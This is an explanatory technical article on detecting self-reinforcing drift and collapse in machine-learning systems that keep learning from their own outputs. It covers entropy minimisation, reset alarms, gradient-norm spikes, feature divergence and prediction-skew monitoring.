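# Early warning signs of self-reinforcing drift in deployed learning systems

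## How a system that learns from its own outputs goes wrong

Most machine-learning models stop learning when their developers deploy them, but some continue. They may update on each new batch of inputs, retrain on text and images that an earlier version produced, or learn from records of what people did after seeing the model's output. Developers do this because the world changes, human labels are expensive, and the system's own outputs cost almost nothing. The risk is self-reinforcing drift, a change in a learning system in which errors in its outputs enter its next update and make similar errors more likely. An early warning sign is a measurement that reveals such drift while accuracy is still acceptable.

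### Once round the loop

The model takes an input, such as a photograph, and produces a prediction, usually a probability for each possible label. Nobody supplies the true label, so the training procedure uses the prediction in its place, as a pseudo-label. (In a generative model, the counterpart is a generated sentence or picture that goes into the next training set.) The update changes the model's parameters so that it produces the same output more readily, and the changed model then processes the next input. A correct pseudo-label lets the model learn without anyone labeling the input, but a wrong one makes it slightly more prone to the same mistake, on this input and on others like it, because all inputs pass through the same parameters.

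*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a small example. A classifier is trained on photographs of female health workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the pictures to distinguish them. "Nurse" is the best guess for every picture, so a classifier that always outputs its best guess labels every new picture "nurse". If the training set starts with 200 nurses and 100 doctors, and each round adds 300 pictures labeled by the model, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83% after one round and 89% after two, even though each guess was reasonable. A model that assigned labels at random in the original two-to-one proportion would keep the share at about 67%. Google researchers began watermarking their system's online translations because they worried about later training on them.

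Taori and Hashimoto prove that a feedback loop can amplify a bias only up to a limit when fresh human labels keep arriving. If each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with the model's labels, and training never moves the bias (the share of "nurse" tags, for instance) more than δ from its level in the training data, then the total amplification stays below δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds follow. This limit is 2δ with equal numbers of each and 10δ when one label in ten is human. With no human labels, the formula gives no limit.

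Four kinds of system run some version of this loop:

- Adapting classifiers update on the unlabelled inputs they receive in service, a practice called test-time adaptation.
- Generative models retrained on generated data learn from what earlier models wrote or drew, and tend to lose variety from one generation to the next.
- Language models that reward themselves sample several answers to a problem and reinforce the majority answer; according to Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, this self-assessed reward eventually goes to its maximum while accuracy falls.
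- Systems retrained on outcomes they influenced learn from data that their own decisions shaped, like the film recommender in *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which narrows what a user sees and then retrains on what the user picks.

An adapting classifier can update on its own outputs with every batch of images, while a generative model does so only once per generation, so a delay of 100 updates may last a minute for the classifier and longer than anyone would wait for the generative model. Several of these systems do well at first. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses the phrase "early success, later collapse" for language models that train on self-assessed rewards (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, here without the verifier), and the same description fits the adapting classifiers.

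### Tent, the basic adapting classifier

Tent, short for test entropy minimisation, is the method from which much of the work on test-time adaptation descends. It needs a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For an input *x* and probabilities $p_c(x)$ over the labels *c*, the entropy is

$$H(p(x)) = -\sum_c p_c(x)\,\ln p_c(x).$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

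*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) builds on the observation that lower-entropy predictions on corrupted images are more often correct, so it updates the network to lower entropy. For each batch, it recomputes the averages and spreads that the network's normalisation layers use to bring internal signals to a common range. It then takes one gradient step to reduce entropy, adjusting the scales and shifts that follow those layers. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. Tent makes its predictions for the current batch before this step, so each update affects only later batches.

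Training a model on its own predictions often works. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. But when Wang and colleagues adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Why the same rule can help in one place and hurt in another is easiest to see with two labels. Write the probability of the first label as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where *z* is the model's raw score, positive if it favours the first label. The slope of the entropy is then

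$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

A step that reduces entropy raises *z* when *z* is positive and lowers it when *z* is negative. This pushes each prediction further toward the side it already favours, without using the true label. The push is useful on balance if most of the model's predictions are right, but if they are wrong for a large group of inputs, it makes the model more confident in those errors.

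Wang and colleagues noticed that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on the most likely label. They rely on shared parameters and whole batches to prevent this. But shared parameters can also move every input toward the same label, which lowers entropy just as well. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists this as one of the shortcuts in entropy minimisation, along with inflating the size of the raw scores. Both lead toward a constant, fully confident output. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to before the first update, when a change in the data has already produced prediction skew, a gap between how often the model predicts each label and how often that label is true. Entropy minimisation, it argues, then pulls uncertain inputs into the over-predicted class, so each update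 starts from a more skewed state than the last.

The end state is collapse, in which the model gives one or a few outputs whatever the input. For a generative model, collapse means losing most of the variety in its outputs. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) use the term more loosely, for any adapting model whose accuracy has fallen below that of an unchanged copy from before deployment. They tested Tent and its successors on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruptions change gradually. On the easiest streams, the unchanged copy averaged 34.1% accuracy and Tent averaged 3.9%.

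A successor called ETA skips uncertain and repetitive inputs, but its accuracy still deteriorated over long runs. In separate runs on single corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then slowly declined. On the long streams of medium difficulty, it averaged 1.1% accuracy, against 17.3% for the frozen model. On an older benchmark a tenth as long, it reached 43.8%, against 18.0% for the frozen model. The failure did not appear on the shorter benchmark, so nobody could have tested a warning sign for it there.

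### Two entropies

Since Tent lowers entropy by design, falling entropy alone says little about whether adaptation is going well. A second quantity, computed from the same predictions, says more. Per-input entropy is the *H* above, usually averaged over the *n* inputs in a batch. Pooled entropy reverses the order of the operations and averages the predictions first:

$$H_{\text{per-input}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p(x_i)), \qquad H_{\text{pooled}} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\right).$$

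Four predictions with two labels are enough to show the difference.

| Four predictions | Per-input entropy (nats) | Pooled entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two of (0.99, 0.01), two of (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| Four of (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Each prediction in both rows has entropy −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056, so you cannot tell the working classifier in the first row from the collapsed one in the second by confidence alone. The entropy of the average prediction does differ. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in the first row, with entropy ln 2 = 0.693, and (0.99, 0.01) in the second, with entropy 0.056.

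*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) uses both formulas in a training objective that lowers the first and raises the second, so that outputs become "individually certain and globally diverse". The second term is included because the first alone would allow the same answer for every input. Pooled entropy can never be lower than average per-input entropy, and the gap between them measures how much the prediction depends on the input. The gap is 0.637 nats in the first row and zero in the second.

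Pooled entropy also has blind spots, which follow from its formula. If all four inputs belong to the first label, the second row describes a perfect classifier. If the classifier in the first row has swapped the two labels, it gets all four inputs wrong, but pooled entropy is still 0.693. A low value may also result simply from a small batch. Sixty-four fully confident predictions can cover at most 64 labels, so with 1,000 possible labels their pooled entropy cannot exceed ln 64, or 4.16 nats, whereas an even spread over all labels would give 6.91.

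Monitors often compute a closely related measure. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) averages the raw scores over a batch, converts that average to probabilities and takes their negative entropy, so a high value means concentrated predictions. It treats a rise above the model's own running average as a sign of approaching collapse.

### Warning before harm, detection after it

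Incoming data change all the time, and most changes call for no action. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) sorts changes by their effect on error. The operator sets a tolerance, say five percentage points above the error measured before deployment. A shift in the incoming data is benign if error stays within the tolerance and harmful if error rises above it. A new camera that raises error from 8% to 10% therefore causes a benign shift, even if its pictures look very different.

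A system that keeps updating can go wrong even when the data is harmless. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on images with the mildest grade of added noise. With a suitable learning rate (the size of each update step), the error stayed within the tolerance. With a very high one, the model assigned every image to the same class after a few updates. Because the updates caused this failure, a monitor that compares only old inputs with new ones would have missed it.

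If error passes the tolerance at update 1,000, an alarm at update 940 gives a warning time of 60 updates, and an alarm at update 1,030 has a detection delay of 30 updates. An alarm on a stream where error never passes the tolerance is a false alarm. Only the first alarm is an early warning, because it leaves time to act before the harm. The second detects the harm after it has started, which is still useful because it limits how long the harm lasts.

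Many papers measure only detection, and some of their methods can do nothing else by design. Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure raises an alarm once labelled data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the tolerance has already been exceeded. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a preset limit, but it also means that the alarm can precede the harm only by mistake. Schirmer and colleagues extend the method to monitor adapting models without labels, and under their assumptions the label-free alarm can never come before the labelled one. They concede that the delays may be too long where late detection is harmful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones to shorten the wait, but it too tests for a breach that has already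 happened.

When the model drifts slowly, detection is delayed for two further reasons. First, these monitors usually track the average error since deployment, so a long good record dilutes a sudden failure. If error stays at 20% for 1,000 equal batches and then jumps to 100%, the average takes another 67 batches to rise by five percentage points, even with every label known. Second, small increases in error take longer to establish than large ones. For the scheme in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay grows as the increase shrinks. Self-reinforcing drift typically starts small, and intervening would be easiest at that stage.

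Detectors can take a long time to raise an alarm after a change begins. In *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), a study of adapting models that monitor themselves, a detector raised alarms after the onset of a change in 43 of 45 runs. It also raised alarms in 8 of 45 matching runs without the change. The median delays were 405 and 501 steps under two schedules for revealing the true values. Press and colleagues found that the growth in network weights that their theory predicts under entropy minimisation became pronounced only after accuracy had collapsed.

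A warning signal can also improve while a model gets worse. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained image encoders (networks that turn pictures into numerical features) on synthetic pictures. The factors that generated the pictures were known, so it was possible to measure when an encoder lost something it had learned. Eight of eleven label-free signals were better in the declining runs than in the stable ones throughout the period after the decline began. The best alarms, chosen with hindsight, came within ten epochs of the onset in 9 of 26 declines. The encoders were in ordinary training, not learning from their own outputs, so the result does not carry over directly to deployed systems, but it makes steadily improving signals poor evidence that a system is working well.

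Researchers occasionally study whether degradation can be predicted before it happens. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks on digit images in which one coloured pixel gave away the label. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, refers to data unlike the training data.) Monin marked the moment when accuracy without the pixel fell persistently more than five points below accuracy with it. A simple predictor used quantities such as confidence, entropy and gradient size from the previous 100 training steps to predict whether that moment would come within the next 200. It was right 74% of the time on unseen runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

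A warning time means little without the false-alarm rate, because a predictor that warns almost constantly will always have warned before the harm. On runs that never degraded, a predictor restricted to current values gave a warning in 75% to 82% of the windows it examined. One that also used the mean, spread and slope over those 100 steps did so in about 3%. Monin's networks learned from true labels, and the study left out runs that degraded too quickly to provide 500 earlier steps. It therefore doesn't establish whether a comparable signal exists in a system that trains on its own mistakes. That question is harder to answer because the loop in such a system acts directly on confidence and entropy.

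## Falling entropy, gradient spikes and distance from the starting model

At each update, entropy minimisation computes the entropy of every prediction and the gradient of that entropy. An operator can log both with almost no overhead, and the simplest alarms for classifiers that adapt use little else. Measuring how far the model has moved from its starting point takes slightly more, because the operator must store a copy of the original parameters or some statistics about the features they produce.

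### An alarm at 0.2 nats

SAR, a more cautious descendant of Tent, has a built-in collapse alarm. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, designed it for streams that upset Tent, such as mixed corruptions or images that arrive sorted by class. SAR skips any input with entropy above 0.4 × ln 1000, or 2.76 nats, and updates the model on the rest. It also favours parameter values around which entropy stays low, so that a small disturbance does little damage. At each update it adds the entropy *E* of the inputs it used to a moving average,

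$$e \leftarrow 0.9\,e + 0.1\,E,$$

and if *e* falls below 0.2, it restores the original parameters.

With 1,000 labels, entropy can reach ln 1000 = 6.91 nats, so the alarm threshold of 0.2 is about 3% of the maximum. A single prediction has an entropy of 0.2 if the model puts about 95% on one label and the rest on one other, or puts about 98% on one label and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999. Good classifiers are often that sure of an easy photograph. Because SAR leaves out uncertain inputs, its average starts far below 6.91 even in a healthy run.

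A downward trend in entropy would not make a usable alarm, since entropy also falls in healthy runs. In one experiment by Press and colleagues, Tent minimised entropy over 100 million small images from a ten-label benchmark without collapsing, though it collapses on their much shorter streams of ImageNet pictures. SAR's rule instead uses an entropy threshold, set very low because, as Niu and colleagues explain, a model that has already collapsed produces very small entropies. The rule therefore detects collapse more than it warns of it. The averaging adds only a little further delay. If entropy dropped from 2 nats to zero at once, *e* would fall below 0.2 after 22 updates.

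Niu and colleagues also added the rule to plain Tent, which shows the alarm's effect without SAR's other protections against collapse. They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer on the most severe corruptions, with the images sorted by class.

| Network and corruption | Frozen model | Tent | Tent with the reset rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 18.0% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
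| ResNet-50, fog | 33.6% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| ResNet-50, defocus blur | 19.8% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50, JPEG compression | 52.3% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Transformer, frost | 26.3% | 12.0% | 39.2% |
| Transformer, defocus blur | 29.1% | 54.4% | 54.4% |

Under Gaussian noise, the reset rule evidently triggered, but late. The ResNet averaged 10.1% accuracy, so if it was right 18% of the time while it worked and never after it collapsed, it spent about 44% of the stream collapsed. Under defocus blur, the ResNet's accuracy was six points below the frozen model's with or without the rule, so the rule apparently never triggered. EATA is ETA plus a penalty for moving away from the original parameters. On low-contrast images, the transformer scored 21.7% using EATA, with or without the reset rule, and 43.9% without any adaptation, so a model can apparently lose half its accuracy without becoming confident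 enough to trigger a reset.

The rule left the healthy runs in the table unchanged, so there is no sign of harmful false alarms. On frosty images it raised the transformer's accuracy well above the frozen model's, presumably because the transformer gained more after each reset than it lost before the next one. But these results are averages over whole streams, so they do not show how many updates passed between the first loss of accuracy and the reset. Nielen and colleagues point out that a model can work for several thousand images, collapse during the last thousand, and still have an acceptable running average. For their medical datasets, they therefore score the final model on images it never adapted to.

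The rule also has little track record. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended SAR in *Adapt in the Wild* and found that the rule fired three times for SAR across all their experiments, and never for the extended version, SAR².

The threshold also does not carry over to other tasks. With two labels, the maximum entropy is 0.69 nats, so 0.2 is 29% of the range, and a model that is 95% sure on average will fall below it. Nielen and colleagues ran SAR with its default settings on three medical datasets with two labels each. With both networks, its accuracy matched the frozen model's to the last reported digit on all three datasets. One possible reason is that the alarm kept going off and undid every update.

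### The gradient spike: cause or effect?

The gradient lists the slope of the entropy with respect to each adjustable parameter. Its norm, the length of that list taken as a vector, measures how strongly a batch pushes the parameters to change. Niu and colleagues recorded the norm while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to images with Gaussian noise. At the third of five severity levels, the norm stayed in a stable range and the model kept working. At the fifth, the norm rose suddenly as the model began to give every image the same label, then fell to almost zero. They estimated that collapse under this noise began at about batch 120, or 7,680 images. Their 2025 paper describes a continual increase before collapse, which would leave more time to react than a sudden jump.

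The formula for two labels suggests why the norm rises and then falls. The slope of the entropy with respect to the score *z* has magnitude |*z*|*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for an undecided prediction, peaks at 0.22 when the model is about 82% sure, and drops to 0.045 at 99% and 0.007 at 99.9%. A batch of hesitant predictions that all become near-certain must pass through the steep region. If the inputs also push the shared parameters toward the same label, their gradients add up instead of partly cancelling. Once the predictions are near-certain, the norm is small. A small norm is therefore as ambiguous as low entropy, because a model that has finished adapting correctly will also have one.

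Niu and colleagues argue that the spike causes the collapse, because certain noisy inputs produce large gradients and the resulting updates destabilize the model. They found no gradient-norm threshold for discarding those inputs that worked across models and corruptions, because the norms differ so much in scale. It was also hard to choose a limit for gradient clipping. On one kind of noise, a limit of 0.1 barely improved on the frozen model, while a limit of 1.0 did not prevent collapse. SAR therefore filters inputs by entropy, as a stand-in for gradient size, with a cut-off of 2.76 nats.

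To test this account, Nielen and colleagues measured the gradient norm that each image produced on its own in the original model, resetting the model after each one. They then sorted the images by that norm and ran a full adaptation on each slice of the ranking. If large-gradient images caused collapse, the top slices should have done worse. Performance was essentially equal across the slices in two settings where adaptation normally succeeds and in two where it normally fails, and in the latter even slices without large-gradient images collapsed. They conclude that the gradient spikes because the model is already drifting toward a degenerate state, where the entropy surface becomes steep. They trace the collapse to the earlier prediction skew that the data shift produced.

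This is good evidence against the idea that some images are harmful from the start. It is weaker evidence about images that become harmful later, because the ranking uses the original model. The spike comes after a hundred or so updates, when other images may produce the largest gradients. Large updates could therefore still speed up a collapse that they did not start.

Researchers disagree about why SAR's filter works. Skipping high-entropy inputs raised the ResNet's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 3.2% to 34.5%, which Niu and colleagues credit to the removal of large gradients. Nielen and colleagues accept that the filter can work, but they argue that it helps because high-entropy inputs lie near the boundary between two labels, and after a data shift many inputs there have crossed to the wrong side. Skipping them leaves a gap in which the classes can separate again.

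Whether gradient spikes cause the failure matters less for warning an operator than for choosing a response. A useful warning signal has to come early and be rare in healthy runs, but it does not have to cause the failure. If drift begins first, then steepens the entropy surface, and only later ruins accuracy, the spike still comes in time. But if the spike is only an effect, clipping it leaves the drift in place, and the operator should stop or reset the model instead. The causal question also affects how much the absence of spikes should reassure the operator, since a slow decline might never pass through such a steep region.

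The timing is less certain than the dispute implies. Both sides place the rise before or at the start of collapse, but Niu and colleagues compare it with the labels the model predicts, and accuracy may fall below an operator's tolerance well before the model gives every image the same label. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, since a single healthy run at a milder severity is not enough to estimate it. Because the norm's scale differs between models and corruptions, an alarm would have to compare the norm with its own recent values, and this case had only about 120 batches.

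### Better, then worse, in two dimensions

Press and colleagues built a simple two-dimensional example of failing adaptation. It has two equally common classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points, with centres one unit either side of the origin. A classifier learns from clean, labelled points to separate the classes. The clouds then turn by 20 degrees and every point receives extra noise, most of it nearly at right angles to the line between the classes. The variance of this noise in its main direction is 4 in one condition and 25 in the other.

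The classifier brings each coordinate to mean zero and variance one, multiplies it by an adjustable scale, and adds the two up with fixed weights:

$$z = w_1 s_1 \hat{x}_1 + w_2 s_2 \hat{x}_2.$$

Tent can change only the scales $s_1$ and $s_2$. Their ratio determines which direction in the plane counts as evidence for a class, and their overall size determines how confident the model is. Tent takes 60,000 steps, each using all 300,000 points.

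With the weaker noise, adaptation reaches a direction that gives high accuracy and stays there. With the stronger noise, it also reaches such a direction, and accuracy improves at first, but it then continues to a direction where both entropy and accuracy are low. Noise that spreads the points widely produces large scores, and therefore confident predictions, whether or not the spread is related to the classes.

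Entropy gives no hint of the turn. Every step goes downhill on the entropy of the whole dataset, so entropy falls while accuracy rises and goes on falling while accuracy drops. The size of the scales is no better. If both are multiplied by a factor *c*, every score becomes *cz*, no predicted label changes, and

$$\frac{dH}{dc} = -c\,z^2\,p(1-p),$$

with *p* taken at the new score. The slope is negative for every point with a nonzero score, so larger scales always reduce entropy. The adapted weights therefore tend to grow in the long run whether or not the model is using the right direction.

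Pooled entropy would not reveal this failure either. The data are symmetric about the origin and the classifier has no offset, so half the points always fall on each side of the decision boundary. The average prediction stays at (0.5, 0.5) and pooled entropy stays at its maximum of 0.693, while the model becomes confidently wrong about many points in both classes. This is a collapse only in Press and colleagues' looser sense. It shows that entropy minimisation can ruin a classifier without a few noisy inputs causing the damage, since every update averages over the entire dataset.

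### Distance from the starting point

Press and colleagues looked for the same weight growth by running ETA with a ResNet-50 on a medium-difficulty stream from Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), their benchmark of 7.5-million-image streams. The adapted weights grew in every layer, but the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. They plot entropy only for the two-dimensional example, so it is unclear whether entropy on CCC changes before or after accuracy falls.

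EATA's penalty keeps the parameters close to their original values, but on the medium CCC streams a vision transformer with EATA averaged 38.5% accuracy, against 42.0% for the frozen model. Accuracy fell to 27.8% when Press and colleagues made the penalty one and a half times as strong, and to 16.5% when they doubled it. A very strong penalty may itself destabilise training, so this is not a clean test of distance as a signal. Still, the results give little reason to think that a model is safe because its parameters have stayed close to their original values.

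It may be more informative to measure distance in the model's features, the numbers that its last layer turns into label scores. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) do this in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, which introduces a method called PeTTA. Before deployment, they record the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the features for each label *y*. During deployment, they keep a running mean $\hat\mu_y$ of the features of inputs that the current model labels *y*. The divergence for that label is

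$$\gamma_y = 1 - \exp\!\left(-(\hat\mu_y - \mu_y)^{\top}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(\hat\mu_y - \mu_y)\right).$$

The divergence is zero if the mean has not moved and approaches one as the mean moves away. With a single feature, a shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.22, one standard deviation gives 0.63 and two give 0.98. The squared shifts add up across features, so small shifts in many features can bring the divergence close to one. PeTTA averages the divergence over the labels it has just predicted. As the average rises, PeTTA pulls the model harder toward its original parameters and incorporates new updates more slowly.

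PeTTA responds to the divergence measure at every step, which changes the course of the run, so its runs cannot show whether an alarm would have come before or after accuracy fell. Testing that would require a model that logs the divergence without responding to it.

The formula also suggests that the divergence could rise when nothing is wrong, since a new camera may move the features of every class without causing errors, and useful adaptation moves them too. The divergence could also miss real errors. If inputs from one class drift into the region of another and take its label, they look like ordinary members of the wrong class, so that class's mean hardly moves and the divergence stays low.

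Niu and colleagues propose two other feature measurements in their 2025 paper, neither of which needs a record of the starting model. Redundancy measures how strongly the features correlate with one another. Inequity starts from the average feature vector $\bar{f}$ of a batch, passes it through the last layer as if it were an image, and compares the entropy of the result with the maximum for *C* labels:

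$$I = \ln C - H(p(\bar{f})).$$

An average over many different classes should resemble none of them, so *I* is near zero. If the model favours one label, the average falls in that label's region and *I* rises.

In the ResNet run that collapsed under severe Gaussian noise, redundancy stayed flat while accuracy was still improving, then jumped when the collapse began. Inequity began to accelerate earlier, in the first phase of adaptation, so it is the best candidate here for a signal that changes before accuracy falls. However, the evidence comes from a handful of curves, with no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. A batch whose images all belong to one class would also raise inequity. Both measurements start higher when the corruption is more severe, so a high reading may reflect the incoming images rather than the updates.

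The starting level still matters. Before adaptation began, Niu and colleagues trained the original ResNet for a few steps on unlabelled images to reduce redundancy and inequity. Tent's final accuracy under Gaussian noise was 2.6% without this preparation, 5.1% after two steps, 16.3% after four and 33.5% after six. The noisy images in the stream were the same each time, though the preparation may have changed the gradients they produced. These results fit Nielen and colleagues' view that the problem exists before the first update better than the view that a few bad images cause it.

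## Skew in the predicted labels

If the problem exists before the first update, an operator can look for it then. Nielen and colleagues point to prediction skew, and a rough check for it only requires counting the labels the model outputs. Interpreting the count is harder because the operator does not know how often each label is true.

### Clusters that merge

An image classifier maps a picture to a point in feature space and assigns the label whose region contains that point. After ordinary training, the pictures of a class form a compact cluster inside their own region. A new scanner or fog moves the points, but the boundaries between regions stay fixed because Tent does not change the final classifier. Some clusters stay where they were, while others move partly across a boundary, and the classifier gives the pictures that crossed the neighbouring class's label.

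Entropy minimisation moves each cluster as a group, whether or not it matches a true class, because nearby points receive similar gradients. In one failing run, more than half of the tumour images had already crossed into the region for normal tissue. The updates drew the tumour and normal images in that region closer together, as though they were a single class, and pulled in more of the tumour images near the boundary.

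Nielen and colleagues compared the label shares before and after adaptation in four cases. In two, a network trained on microscope images of tissue from one hospital was adapted to images from another. The other two use ImageNet photographs with added noise or fog. The table shows the share of the label that the model over-predicts most.

| Data | Label | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
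|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation removed most of the skew in the first hospital pair but turned a strong skew into collapse in the second. Predictions on the foggy photographs also collapsed, perhaps because fog looks like the steam around a geyser.

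Pooled entropy, computed from the predicted label shares, starts at 0.66 nats in the stable hospital pair and 0.42 in the pair that collapses, where the maximum is 0.69. Label shares give nearly the same value as average probabilities when predictions are confident. Pooled entropy is less useful in the fog case. If the other 999 labels evenly divided the remaining 74.5% of predictions, it would be 5.71 nats out of a possible 6.91, which does not look alarming. The share of the most common label is a clearer warning sign here, since the model predicts geysers more than 100 times as often as they occur.

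Skew can show up in the first batch, where the model would label about 16 of 64 foggy photographs as geysers. Under Tent, predictions then concentrated on a single class within a few hundred batches. Milder skew takes longer to establish. In a batch of 32 tissue images with equally common classes, chance alone moves the share of either label by about nine percentage points, so 63% "normal" in one batch could easily be chance. Over ten batches, the chance variation falls to about three points, and a 63% share is unlikely to be chance.

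But a warning of collapse may come after harm has already begun. If the model labels 85% of images normal and only 49.6% are, at least 35.4% of its labels are wrong before adaptation begins, which is more error than most operators would tolerate. The same subtraction gives an error of at least 13% in the stable pair, where an operator who switched adaptation off in response to the skew would have prevented the repair.

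### Does the starting skew decide the outcome?

Four cases are too few to show where between 0.66 and 0.42 nats the danger begins, or whether one threshold would suit other networks and datasets. Direct evidence also shows that the starting point alone does not determine whether a run collapses. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, adapted a ResNet-50 to severe fog with seven methods, 100 times each, updating after every image. They counted a run as collapsed if accuracy fell below 5%. Tent collapsed in all 100 runs, while ETA, SAR and their own method, OriTTA, never did. Three newer methods related to Tent collapsed in 33, 62 and 66 runs.

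All seven methods started with the same network and the same set of foggy images, so they had the same starting skew. For the three newer methods, the outcome varied even between runs of the same method that differed only in their random seed, which also set the order of the images. A strong starting skew is therefore better treated as a risk factor for drift than as a prediction of it.

There is fairly good evidence that the skew contributes to the collapse, because Nielen and colleagues also tried removing it. They kept a running estimate of each label's share and divided each image's entropy by the share of its predicted label, so that over-predicted labels no longer dominated the update. On the foggy photographs, the skew faded and was gone by about batch 400. On the tissue images, plain Tent fell to about 50% accuracy, which is chance level, for a substantial fraction of the hospital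 pairs, while the reweighted version did so for none of them.

In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the length of the averaging window. When ImageNet pictures arrived sorted by class, the ResNet reached 38.2% accuracy with a running estimate that had a memory of roughly ten batches, and 46.8% with a memory of roughly 100. A short window makes a run of one class look like the model's bias toward that class. A longer window reduces this error but is slower to register a real change, and the same tradeoff applies when choosing a window for a monitor.

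### Watching the labels narrow

After the first update, one can check whether the model is using fewer and fewer labels. Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, track the effective number of classes among the pseudo-labels. This number is commonly computed as the exponential of pooled entropy, which turns 0.66 nats into 1.9 labels and 0.42 nats into 1.5. In their runs with a vision transformer, the number fell gradually even when all classes were equally common, and error crept up late in the stream. With fast updates and a changing mix of classes, the number fell quickly and the model collapsed. The gradual fall could serve as an early warning because it began before the late rise in error, but Amar and Lindenbaum present the curves without an alarm level or a count of false alarms.

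Lim and colleagues use their concentration measure to trigger resets in a method called ASR, for adaptive and selective reset. Let $\hat p_t$ be the probabilities that the softmax function produces from the average raw scores of batch *t*. The concentration is then

$$Q_t = \sum_c \hat p_{t,c}\,\ln \hat p_{t,c},$$

which with 1,000 labels ranges from −6.91 for an even spread to zero for a single label. The running average is

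$$\bar Q_t = \mu\,\bar Q_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,Q_t,$$

and the alarm goes off as soon as $Q_t$ exceeds $\bar Q_{t-1}$. ASR then restores the layers nearest the output to their original values, and more of them if the excess is large.

A quantity that fluctuates around its own average would exceed it about half the time, so the average's starting value matters. Lim and colleagues set it well above the usual concentration, both at the beginning and after each reset. The average then falls toward the current concentration, and the alarm goes off when they meet. Rising concentration makes them meet sooner, but they will meet even if nothing changes, so the timing of ASR's resets depends partly on how many updates have passed since the last one. Suppose μ is 0.995, the average starts 2 nats too high, and the concentration fluctuates by 0.05 nats from batch to batch. The gap shrinks to the size of the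 fluctuations after about 740 updates, and a healthy model is reset soon afterwards. (The full method slows the average down when the current model disagrees with the frozen one, which delays the reset.)

Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy for ETA on CCC-Hard, the most difficult level of CCC, as evidence that concentration tracks collapse. They print it without a minus sign, but by their definition higher concentration should go with lower accuracy, so 0.88 is presumably the size of a negative correlation. It falls to 0.77 when they leave out the largest tenth of the raw scores. The correlation compares concentration and accuracy at the same moment, in a run known to collapse. Any measurement that differs between a working model and a collapsed one would do well on such a test, whether it changed before accuracy or after it.

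The order of averaging also mattered. Averaging the probabilities instead of the raw scores gives ordinary pooled entropy. With that version, accuracy on CCC-Hard was 0.69%, lower than the frozen model's 1.27%. ASR's usual version reached about 22% when combined with ROID, an adaptation method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. Lim and colleagues explain that averaging probabilities lets many uncertain predictions dilute the confident ones, which drive the updates.

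A batch of four images with two possible labels shows the difference. Two images have a raw score of +10, favouring the first label, and two have a score of −4, favouring the second. The predicted labels split evenly, and the average probability of the first label is 0.51, so pooled entropy is at its maximum of 0.693. The average raw score is +3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.19. ASR's measure therefore responds to one label having stronger scores, even if both labels are equally frequent. It could detect skew earlier than a count of labels, but it could also raise an alarm over a batch with no skew. The 0.69% result doesn't prove that pooled entropy is useless as a signal, because the two measures have different normal ranges and a starting value that suits one may not suit the other.

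Lim and colleagues also ran ETA on a CCC-Hard stream where all classes were equally common, and plotted how often it predicted ten randomly chosen labels, measuring every 1,000 batches. The predictions were varied at first, but the variety dropped abruptly, and eventually the model predicted none of the ten. An abrupt drop leaves less time to respond than the gradual narrowing that Amar and Lindenbaum saw, but with measurements 1,000 batches apart, a decline over several hundred batches would also look abrupt.

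### Collapse or skewed data?

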